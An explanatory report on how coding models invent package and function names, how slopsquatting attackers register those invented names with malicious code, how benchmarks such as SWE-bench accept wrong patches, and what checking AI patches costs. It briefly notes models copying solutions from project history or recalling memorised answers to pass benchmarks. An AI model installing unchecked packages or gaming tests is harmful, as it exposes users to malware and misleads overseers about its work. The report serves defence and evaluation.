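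Churilov's results also suggest that different models still invent some of the same names. All five models in his study invented the same 104 names, and just over half of these were one character away from a real package. He suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which refer to a package by an informal name.

### Invented functions and parameters

Invented functions and parameters are harder to count than invented packages because no single registry lists the real ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran code that six models had written for Python tasks and looked for four kinds of error, such as a missing module or a call to a function the library lacks. By this measure, 8.1% to 40% of the answers used library features that don't exist, depending on the model and the tasks.

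The upper end probably overstates the problem. The researchers read samples of the failures and found that, in two of the three task collections, more than a third came from unclear tasks. For example, a task might mention a "dataset", and the model would write code for a pandas table when the test supplied a different kind of object. The code then crashed with the same type of error that an invented name would cause. The models were also mostly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.

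This rate is per answer, and one answer can contain dozens of calls, so it doesn't show that models invent functions more often than packages.

### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent. The word combines "slop", meaning poor AI output, with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspellings of popular names. An attacker can find invented names by asking a model many programming questions and checking which of the packages it suggests do not exist, then upload malicious code under those names for developers to install. Churilov's survey cost about $1,160 in model fees, and uploading packages is free.

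In the best-known test, described by Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 questions and found that some kept recommending `pip install huggingface-cli`. The command looks right because the real tool is called `huggingface-cli`, but the package has a different name. The security company Aikido gives the correct command as `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Lanyado uploaded a harmless, empty package under the invented name, and it was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. Alibaba had copied the false command into the instructions for one of its public projects. The download count does not distinguish people who followed a model's advice directly from those who copied the command from pages like Alibaba's.

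Invented names can also spread through instructions written for agents. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traces the name `react-codeshift` to a set of 47 model-written instruction files published in October 2025. The name blends two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. By January 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories, mostly direct copies of the first. Eriksen, who works at Aikido, then registered the name with an empty package. After an initial burst from automated scanners, the package received one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the instructions, which is plausible, although download statistics alone can't prove it.

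There is less evidence of actual attacks. Churilov tracked 2,282 invented names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them (1.1%) in that time. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. The purpose of most of the others is unknown, since researchers and security companies also reserve names. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

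Churilov's list of 104 shared names became public by accident in April 2026 and stayed online for six months. Publication did not noticeably attract attackers. One of the 104 published names was registered, as were 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* describes a larger campaign called PhantomRaven. The attackers chose package names that exploit hallucinations, and their packages fetched malicious code from an outside server during installation. This shows that attackers have adopted the technique, but the names do not prove that a particular victim found the package through a model.

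### Looking up package names

The simplest defence is to look up every package name before installing it. Churilov checked almost 2,500 names live in less than two and a half hours, even though he checked each one in two rounds and by two methods.

However, a lookup can't catch an invented name once someone has registered it. Spracklen and colleagues therefore regard a simple lookup as ineffective against a deliberate attack. According to *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small models hallucinated already existed on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes of better-known ones. A check needs further evidence, such as a package's age, publisher or number of users. A list of approved popular packages would block most attacks, but it would also block legitimate new packages, and someone would have to maintain the list.

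Researchers have also tried to stop models from producing package names that do not exist. One method is to search a database for relevant real packages and add them to the prompt. In the study of eight models, this reduced the rate of invented packages in Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. In Rust, the rates of the three models tested changed by two percentage points or less. Spracklen and colleagues also retrained two models on answers without invented packages. One model's rate fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the share of programming exercises it solved also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

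### Comparing calls with the library

Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright are static analysers that can find calls to invented functions in a real package. They read files that list a library's functions and the types of value each parameter accepts, and report calls that do not match them.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static tools detected 14% to 85% of the library hallucinations, depending on the model and the tasks, and 16% to 70% of all errors. Some of these detections were accidental. In one sample of hallucinations from data science tasks, the type checkers flagged 57% of the cases but identified the right problem in only 38%.

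The researchers examined 600 failures by hand to estimate how much such tools could improve, and judged which failures a static method could plausibly catch. The limit was 77% for the data science tasks, 70.5% for a second collection and 48.5% for a third. Some errors depend on data that isn't available to the checker, such as a column that mixes numbers and text. The checkers miss others because the library's published types are too vague. For example, `np.random.choice` picks random items from a one-dimensional list, but neither checker reported an error when a model gave it a list of pairs.

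Detecting an error also did not reliably lead to a repair. The researchers gave failing programs to o3-mini, an OpenAI model, along with the checker's report. With Mypy's reports, the share of GPT-4's data science programs that ran without crashing rose from 76.8% to 82.5%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%. The researchers do not report what share of the hallucinations the repairs removed. The proportion of remaining errors that involved invented features fell on the data science tasks but did not improve consistently on the others. This measure is hard to interpret because it can rise even as the number of invented features falls, if the repairs remove a larger share of the other errors.

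Fixed rules did better on a narrower problem. Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, built a tool that works in four steps:

1. It parses the code into an abstract syntax tree, a structured map of the program that shows every import and function call.
2. It loads each imported library and lists the functions that the library actually offers.
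3. It compares the calls in the code with that list.
4. It replaces an unknown name with the closest real one, adds missing imports and rewrites certain mismatched calls.

For example, the tool changes `pd.read_exel` to `pd.read_excel`. It also changes `pd.read_excel('f.csv')` to `pd.read_csv('f.csv')`, because the file has a `.csv` extension.

The researchers tested the tool on 200 short programs that used five popular libraries. It detected 141 of the 161 faulty programs (87.6%) and correctly repaired 124 of them (77% of the 161). It raised no false alarms on the other 39. The whole test took less than 0.2 seconds on a laptop.

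These results probably overstate how well the tool works. The researchers had GPT-5 produce the programs and selected faults of the kinds that the tool targets. In 48 of the faulty programs, the only problem was a missing import, which is an ordinary mistake rather than an invented name. The 39 clean programs are also too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a team checked 1,000 programs and 30 contained an invented name, the tool would find about 26 of the 30. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would also flag about 49 correct programs.

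### What the checks cost and what they miss

Checking names takes much less effort than reading a patch. A team can run a registry lookup and a type checker automatically on every change, and an invented name then usually requires only a few seconds of computing and another attempt by the model. The lookup has to come before installation, because a malicious package can run harmful code as soon as someone installs it. An agent that approves its own install commands may skip the lookup.

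Wrong names do more harm when they pass a check for invented names. The tool by Khati and colleagues replaced `np.arrya` with `np.array`, a real function that creates a list of numbers. The task required `np.mean`, which calculates an average, so the corrected program still gave the wrong result even though it no longer contained an invented name.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues saw something similar when they restricted models to calls that a library's documentation allows. One task asked for a horizontal stem plot, a chart that draws each value as a line with a marker at the end. Without the restriction, the model added a parameter that the installed library did not have. With it, the model used three real parameters that set the style of the lines and markers, but the plot was still not horizontal.

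Models can also invent packages when they try to fix bugs. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a coding agent that recommended installing a nonexistent package, `starlette-reverse-proxy`, after its program crashed. The installation failed, which exposed the mistake immediately. If the package had existed, the installation would have succeeded, and a developer would still have had to check whether the package was safe and whether a missing package had caused the crash at all.

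## How often are models' bug fixes wrong, and how often do tests miss it?

A patch that refers only to real packages and functions can still leave the bug in place. No registry lists correct patches, so researchers judge them by running tests or asking the code's maintainers, and the two methods give very different results. In a March 2026 study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how strictly they judged human-written patches. Some of the rejected patches worked but were badly written. Tests also fail some patches that fix the bug, so a model's test score can understate as well as overstate how many bugs it fixes.

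### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Each task in SWE-bench, which dates from 2023, comes from an issue (a bug report or a request) that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the developers' patch nor the tests that will grade its own. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests:

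- Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once a patch resolves the issue.
- The others, called regression tests, pass on the original code and should still pass afterwards. If one of them fails, the patch has broken something.

A patch succeeds only if it passes every test in both sets.

In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks from SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, three to a task, and filtered out those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, cites an analysis that classes 87% of the selected tasks as bug fixes. The engineers estimated that someone who knew the code could finish 39% of the tasks in under 15 minutes and another 52% within an hour. Nearly half the tasks come from a single project,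 the web framework Django.

One Django task shows how a patch could pass and still be wrong. Django's function `authenticate` takes a username and a password and looks the user up in the database. The issue complained that it queried the database even when it had no username. But some sites identify people by email address, and their code may pass `email=` in place of `username=`, so the function has to look for the address before it gives up. In simplified form, the code with the developers' fix looks like this:

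```python
def authenticate(username=None, password=None, **other):
    if username is None:
        username = other.get("email")
    if username is None or password is None:
        return None
    return find_user(username, password)
```

The fix is the second `if` and the `return None` below it. To find out whether GPT-5.2 had seen this patch in training, OpenAI asked the model to recall it from memory. GPT-5.2 reproduced both new lines but put them at the top of the function:

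```python
def authenticate(username=None, password=None, **other):
    if username is None or password is None:
        return None
    if username is None:
        username = other.get("email")
    return find_user(username, password)
```

OpenAI describes this as the exact patch, but where the early return is placed matters. A call without any username now returns immediately, without querying the database, so a test for the reported issue would pass. But a call with `email="ana@example.com"` also has no `username`, so the function returns before reading the address and Ana can't log in. Unless a regression test logs in by email, the grader would accept this patch even though it locks people out.

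### Current scores

According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June. SWE-bench Pro grades patches the same way but has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

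The FrontierCode benchmark, from the maker of the coding agent Devin, grades patches by whether maintainers would merge them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 26.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' private code, in areas such as billing and tax, so models are unlikely to have seen the solutions.

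| Benchmark | What counts as success | Score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Passing all the hidden tests | 95.0% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Passing all the hidden tests | 80.3% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Meeting every hard requirement, with credit for quality | 45.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |
| Real-SWE | Resolving a task in private company code | 38.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |

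FrontierCode gives a patch zero if it misses any of the maintainers' hard requirements, and otherwise scores it by how many of the remaining criteria it meets. The overall score is therefore not the share of patches that work. The share of attempts that met all the hard requirements is at least 45.5% and probably higher.

Larger tasks and stricter criteria also widen the gaps between models' scores. The six models that Cognition compares scored between 47.0% and 54.6% on the previous version of FrontierCode, and between 23.9% and 45.5% on the new one. The developers' own solutions to the new tasks change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in the previous version. Cognition and Specific Labs each published results on a benchmark they designed themselves, and Cognition sells a product in this market. Epoch AI's catalogue entry for the benchmark, *FrontierCode 1.1*, labels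 the earlier version "Not enough info".

### Tests that reject good patches

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. In 82 of the tasks (59.4%), faults in the tests or the description made the task extremely difficult or impossible, even for a capable person.

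The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes ignored the notes programmers add about data types. The developers' patch added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. A model that fixes the tool with a function called `read_type_notes` will fail because the import fails before any test runs.

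In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the task description left out. For example, the mathematics library SymPy has a function, `nthroot_mod`, that solves equations of the form *xⁿ = a* in arithmetic with remainders. According to the task description, the function misses the solution 0 in some cases. But the developers' pull request had fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

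The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 tasks are all sound. Epoch AI had estimated a lower share, 5% to 10%. Brand and Denain based that estimate on 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, of which they read 40 and judged 14 invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The two audits differ in which tasks they sampled and how they judged them, so the true figure depends partly on how much an engineer can reasonably expect a model to infer.

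Both organisations also object that models may have been trained on the answers. The projects are public, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some task descriptions or patches word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix's new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers where it belonged.

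The two defects make each other worse. One Django task requires a parameter named `edit_only` that its description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1, and included it in its fix. A model that had not memorized this detail would fail even if its fix were equally good. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, failing only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty. The score alone doesn't show whether it inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code or remembered it.

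OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Engineers working separately, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. The news site The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

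### Tests that accept bad patches

Neither audit was well suited to finding tests that are too lenient. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only tasks that o3 often failed. Models will usually pass a task whose tests accept an incomplete fix, so that task is unlikely to be in the sample. The 59.4% figure is therefore useful mainly as evidence about tests that reject correct patches, and it tells us very little about how often wrong patches pass.

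The audit of SWE-bench Pro did count lenient tests. The agents named weak coverage as the main problem in 4.1% of all the tasks (30), and the engineers named it in 9.4% (69). OpenAI notes that an incomplete fix can pass on these tasks. The percentages measure how many tasks have weak tests, not how many patches are wrong, since a model may well have written a complete fix even where the tests would have accepted an incomplete one. They could also be too low, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter let through.

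Running more tests is another way to find bad patches. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch that breaks a distant part of the program can pass. Wang and colleagues, cited by Brand and Denain, ran the full test suites and found that some of the models' patches did break other tests. They concluded that even a full suite can miss new bugs. But a new test that accepts only the behaviour of the developers' own patch will also fail good patches that behave differently in ways the task didn't specify.

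The makers of FrontierCode tried to reduce both kinds of error at once. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how the maintainers who wrote the tasks also tried to cheat on them, by submitting deliberately wrong or incomplete solutions and tightening the criteria when one passed. They then wrote a valid solution unlike their own to see whether the grader would reject it. Two of the grading methods bear directly on bug fixes:

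- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they must fail, as any reproduction test should.
- If a patch uses other function names or error messages than the reference solution, a language model adapts the tests to match before they run. A solution like `read_type_notes` would then get a fair trial.

Cognition reports an 81% improvement over other benchmarks but describes the figure inconsistently. In one place it is a lower rate of wrongly accepted patches than SWE-bench Pro's, and in another it is a reduction in grading errors of both kinds. The second method also depends on a language model adapting the tests correctly.

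### METR's study of maintainers

METR asked four active maintainers, who decide what code enters their projects, to judge models' patches so that it didn't have to decide which tests to trust. Two maintain the machine learning library scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx, and one the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest a mid-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5 from late 2025.

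The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' patches on GitHub as though they were ordinary pull requests. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests and 31 had failed. METR used the failed patches to see how often good patches fail the tests. For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason, and rated how close it was to being ready to merge. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests, but not which ones.

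METR also mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so reviewers may reject a patch that another reviewer, or the same project some years earlier, would have accepted. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

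The adjusted scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. The models passed the tests on about 56 of every 100 tasks, and the maintainers would have merged the patches for about 21, a gap of 35 points. The adjustment divides 21 by 0.68, which gives 31 and reduces the gap to about 25. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made all the decisions.

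The same numbers give a rough range for the tests' miss rate, the share of wrong fixes that they accept. This assumes that all 44 attempts that failed the tests were wrong. If the 25 in the gap were also wrong, the tests missed 25 of 69 wrong fixes, or 36%. If only 10 of the 25 were wrong and the rest were merely badly written, the tests missed 10 of 54, or 19%. The figure of 10 is invented to show how much the miss rate depends on the reasons for rejection. A developer looking at a patch that has already passed will care more about the share of passing patches that are wrong, which would be 45% or 18% on these two assumptions.

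METR's small check supports the assumption about the 44. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of these issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, while METR's sample was tiny and not random. Correcting for that case barely changed METR's results.

The gap between test results and maintainers' decisions matters more for longer tasks. METR also estimated the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a person. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by maintainers. The estimates are unstable because nearly all the tasks in the benchmark are short, but METR considers the large difference between the two measures its firmest result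 of this kind. It is much less certain that the gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when METR counted only models that had led the field on release.

The maintainers also recorded how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write a proper fix from scratch. Comparing the two would show directly whether checking a model's patch saved time, but METR's account of the study doesn't include either figure.

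METR lists several limits of the study. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review, so the study doesn't show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognised some of the old human patches. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study also used only one benchmark and one simple set of tools for the agents, and every model in it is now at least a year old. METR thinks the results make its earlier finding that AI tools slowed experienced developers down slightly less surprising, but the study didn't measure working speed.

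### Rejected for style or rejected as wrong?

METR's maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it failed at core functionality, meaning it did not resolve the issue or had bugs of its own; it broke other code; or its code quality was poor, meaning it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. This report counts patches rejected for either of the first two reasons as wrong fixes. Those rejected for code quality may still work.

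The kinds of failure varied from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude 4 Opus, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. These changes are inconsistent, so they don't show that maintainers reject newer models' patches more often for style and less often for being wrong.

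To separate small complaints from large ones, METR recalculated the results using the ratings of progress, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to something mergeable. The unadjusted gap fell from 35 points to 24, so about a third of it came from patches that were nearly finished. The rest came from patches that needed more work, but such a patch can still remove the bug, for instance if it is in the wrong part of the program. The share of patches that maintainers rejected is therefore best read as a ceiling on the share of wrong fixes. The ceiling is rough because reviewers who couldn't run the tests may have accepted some faulty patches.

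FrontierCode blurs the same line on purpose. One of its tasks asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings, and for the whole program to use it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. With the wording of the message replaced, its code looked like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line of the message\n";
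std::cerr << "second line of the message\n";
```

The patch shows the user the same text as the maintainer's version, which sends the whole message through `LOG_WARNING`. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of the patch's message will go there. This is a sensible objection, and the maintainer made logging the whole message that way a hard requirement, so the patch scores zero even though it works. A score of 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore does not mean that half or more of the patches fail to work.

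### Security fixes

Passing tests are particularly weak evidence that a patch has removed a vulnerability, which is a bug that an attacker can exploit. Ordinary tests cover expected inputs, so they can miss the unexpected ones that attackers look for. The usual check is to run the known attack against the patched program, but a patch can block that attack without removing the underlying flaw.

A case described by Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, shows how close an incomplete fix can come. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives into a folder. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, where the two dots mean "one folder up", and the library would write it outside the chosen folder. An attacker could use this to overwrite other files. In 2016, the project's developers added a check that the full path of each file starts with the path of the folder:

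| File's full path | Starts with `/tmp/x/target`? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/x/target/notes.txt` | Yes | Correctly accepted |
| `/tmp/x/escape.txt` | No | Correctly refused |
| `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` | Yes | Wrongly accepted |

The last file belongs to a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the same letters. A test built from the reported attack would pass, and so would tests with longer chains of dots. The project fixed this more than nine years later by comparing paths with `/tmp/x/target/`, including the final slash. The weakness comes from judging a patch by the same attack that guided its author. It is not limited to models, since people wrote this incomplete fix.

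Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that attacks its own patches. One agent receives a description of a vulnerability and writes a working attack. Another changes the program until that attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different attack on the same flaw in the patched program, and the second has to block any it finds. Separate software runs every attack, so neither agent decides whether it has succeeded. The software records an attack that times out or can't start as inconclusive, since a broken test setup could otherwise look like a successful repair.

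The researchers ran the system on 101 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java projects. In 41% of the runs, the attacking agent found a new attack that worked after the patch had blocked the original one. All of those patches would have passed a test that used only the original attack. The true share of incomplete patches could be higher, because the agent had a limited number of tries and may have missed some attacks.

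The researchers graded the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. Claude Code, working from the same description in a single pass, blocked 78.1% of the attacks that the project's official fix blocks, and the new system blocked 84.7%. Claude Code also blocked 42.1% of the attacks that still work after the official fix, and the new system blocked 62.5%. Projects later repaired 14 of the gaps in their official fixes, in one case nine and a half years after the original patch.

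A patch for an ordinary bug can also create a vulnerability. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) examined patches for more than 20,000 issues from SWE-bench. They ran three static analysers on the code before and after each patch, kept the files in which at least two of the tools reported a new problem, and inspected those reports by hand. The patches by Llama 3.3, an older open model, introduced 135 vulnerabilities, or fewer than one for every 150 issues. The developers' patches for the same issues introduced 12.

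The difference was much smaller for a newer model, GPT-5.4 nano. On the 2,294 issues in the benchmark's test set, it introduced three vulnerabilities and the developers introduced two, numbers too small to show a real difference. Four agents that used tools also introduced vulnerabilities. OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, introduced the most, 44, but 35 of them came from three issues. The true totals are probably higher for both models and developers, because static analysers recognise only known patterns and the researchers discarded anything that only one analyser found. The vulnerable patches tended to change more files. Most of Llama's came from bug reports that lacked example code, steps to reproduce the problem or a description of the expected behaviour, so reviewers could check patches for such reports more carefully.

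A security fix can also block the attack but break something that users need. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, tested for both failures in web applications that models had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. Each application had one set of tests for its functions and another that tried to attack it, and a repair counted only if the application passed both. Repairs were most trustworthy when the model worked on a single file and least trustworthy when it worked on a whole project. Repeated rounds of testing and repair did better than a single round, but the benefit was uneven for whole projects. Detailed reports of a vulnerability often helped the model repair it, but even then some of the repaired applications were still insecure or no longer worked properly.

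## When does checking a fix cost more than writing one?

A patch that passes its tests may still be wrong, so a developer has to spend time checking it. If checking takes long enough, the developer could have saved time by fixing the bug without a language model. This report's own calculation below illustrates when this happens. Its numbers are hypothetical except where the text names a source.

### The break-even point

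The calculation starts with four quantities:

- *S* is the cost of solving the bug directly, without a language model.
- *G* is the cost of getting a patch from the model, including writing the request and waiting.
- *V* is the cost of checking the patch.
- *p* is the chance that the patch is correct.

Suppose that the check never makes a mistake and that a rejected patch teaches the developer nothing. The developer always pays *G* + *V*, and with probability 1 − *p* also has to fix the bug from scratch. The expected cost is *G* + *V* + (1 − *p*)*S*, which is lower than *S* only if

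**G + V < pS**

For a bug that takes 60 minutes to fix directly, the limits look like this:

| Chance that the patch is correct | Most time that *G* + *V* can take |
|---|---|
| 0.11 | 6.6 minutes |
| 0.35 | 21 minutes |
| 0.53 | 31.8 minutes |

The three success rates come from work on automatic filters, which a later section covers. At the lowest rate, a developer who spends five minutes on the request has less than two minutes left to judge the patch.

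*V* should include only the extra checking that a model's patch needs. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a figure from Google that the author of an average change does about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. A developer's own patch goes through the same review, so *V* should not include all of that time. If it did, almost every model patch would be ruled out. The extra time is what a developer needs to understand code they didn't write.

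Bhati also proposes a measure, the Verification Tax, which divides the cost of automated tests, review, security analysis and rework by the cost of generating the code. If generation takes 5 minutes and the checks and rework take 15, the ratio is 3. A model that cut generation to 1 minute would raise the ratio to 15, even though the total time would fall from 20 minutes to 16. The ratio therefore can't show whether a patch was worth having. Bhati warns against simply minimising it, since a team can get a low ratio by skipping tests.

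### The cost of a missed error

Real checks accept some wrong patches. Let *m* be the check's miss rate and *D* the total cost of each wrong patch it accepts, including the work of finding and repairing the damage later. The expected cost becomes

**G + V + (1 − p)(1 − m)S + (1 − p)mD**

The third term covers wrong patches that the check catches, after which the developer fixes the bug by hand. The last term covers wrong patches that the check misses. The table uses the same 60-minute bug, with *G* = 5, *V* = 15, *p* = 0.5 and *D* = 600, so a missed error adds ten hours.

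| Expected minutes spent on | *m* = 0.2 | *m* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting and checking the patch | 20 | 20 |
| Fixing the bug by hand after a rejection | 24 | 29.4 |
| Dealing with missed errors | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 104 | 55.4 |

Using the model with the weaker check takes far longer than the 60 minutes of direct work, while using it with the stronger check saves less than five minutes. Using the model takes as long as direct work when the check's miss rate is 3.7%.

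Measured miss rates can be much higher. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 Django patches. All the patches had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set of tests. The models could read the project, run code and write their own tests. They accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and its effort setting, and rejected correct patches about 9% of the time. Reviews by Opus 5.5, the most expensive model, cost about 9 cents each.

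Such a review costs only 9 cents, so *V* is close to zero. By the researchers' count, the stricter tests reject about one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests. With that rate, a miss rate of 45% and the same values of *S*, *G* and *D*, the expected time is about 56 minutes, compared with about 105 for accepting every patch without review. The review is therefore well worth the money, but using reviewed patches is barely faster than fixing the bug by hand, and false alarms at the average rate would use up that saving. The true miss rate is uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the bug report may not require what the failing test checks.

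Adding more AI reviewers may help only a little, because they can miss the same errors. Two checks that each missed 45% of wrong patches would together miss about 20% if their errors were independent. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. A stricter check can also do harm if there is only one patch to judge. In the same paper, a filter on agents' patches cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and had no replacements for them.

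### When to stop retrying

After rejecting a patch, a developer can ask for another. Suppose a model can fix 60 of 100 bugs, succeeding on half of its tries at those, but can never fix the other 40. The developer doesn't know which bugs are which. The first try fixes 30 bugs. Of the 70 that remain, the model can fix 30, so the second try fixes 15, or 21%. The third fixes 7.5 of the remaining 55, or 14%. The chance of success drops because each failure makes it more likely that the bug is one the model can't fix.

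The break-even rule applies to each try separately. If a try costs 0.2*S*, it is worth making only while its chance of success is above 0.2, so the developer should stop after two. For a 60-minute bug, each try then costs 12 minutes. With a perfect check, the expected totals are as follows:

| Most tries before fixing the bug by hand | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 54 minutes |
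| 2 | 53.4 minutes |
| 3 | 55.5 minutes |
| 5 | 63.1 minutes |

The second try saves little, and a developer who allows five does worse than one who never uses the model.

Success rates also fall in practice when a model retries its failures. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, gpt-5.4-mini, six attempts at each of 75 bugs from Python projects. In 60% of these attempts, it passed the tests that reveal the bug. When the researchers retried the failures with the same prompt, the rate fell to 30%. For the larger gpt-5.4, it fell from 81% to 44%. The researchers retried each of the small model's 181 failures in five different ways, and 63 never led to a success.

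A plain retry with the small model cost about 2 cents, and tests checked the patches, so there was little reason to stop early. Stopping early matters more when a person has to read each patch. Retries succeeded 39% of the time when the model had a record of its failed attempt and 30% of the time when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. But 11 of the 71 successful retries with a record broke other tests, compared with 3 of 54 without one.

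Assuming that every problem is equally hard makes retrying look much more effective than it is. Iyengar reports that one older model solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If it had that chance on every problem, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured rates for individual problems give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. The pattern is similar for bugs. All 175 systems whose results he examined failed to solve the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

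Retrying is also riskier when the check is imperfect. With a miss rate of 20%, the same 100 bugs would turn out like this:

| Try | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 14 |
| Second | 12 | 8.8 |
| Third | 4.8 | 6.1 |

By the third try, an accepted patch is more likely to be wrong than right, because most of the remaining bugs are ones the model can't fix, and any patch accepted for those bugs is wrong.

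Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with models of that time. For each programming exercise, they generated 200 solutions, accepted the first that passed basic tests, and deducted points if it failed stricter ones. Even assuming free computing, the best number of tries was often five or fewer. When a wrong solution lost more points than a correct one earned, the best number was sometimes zero.

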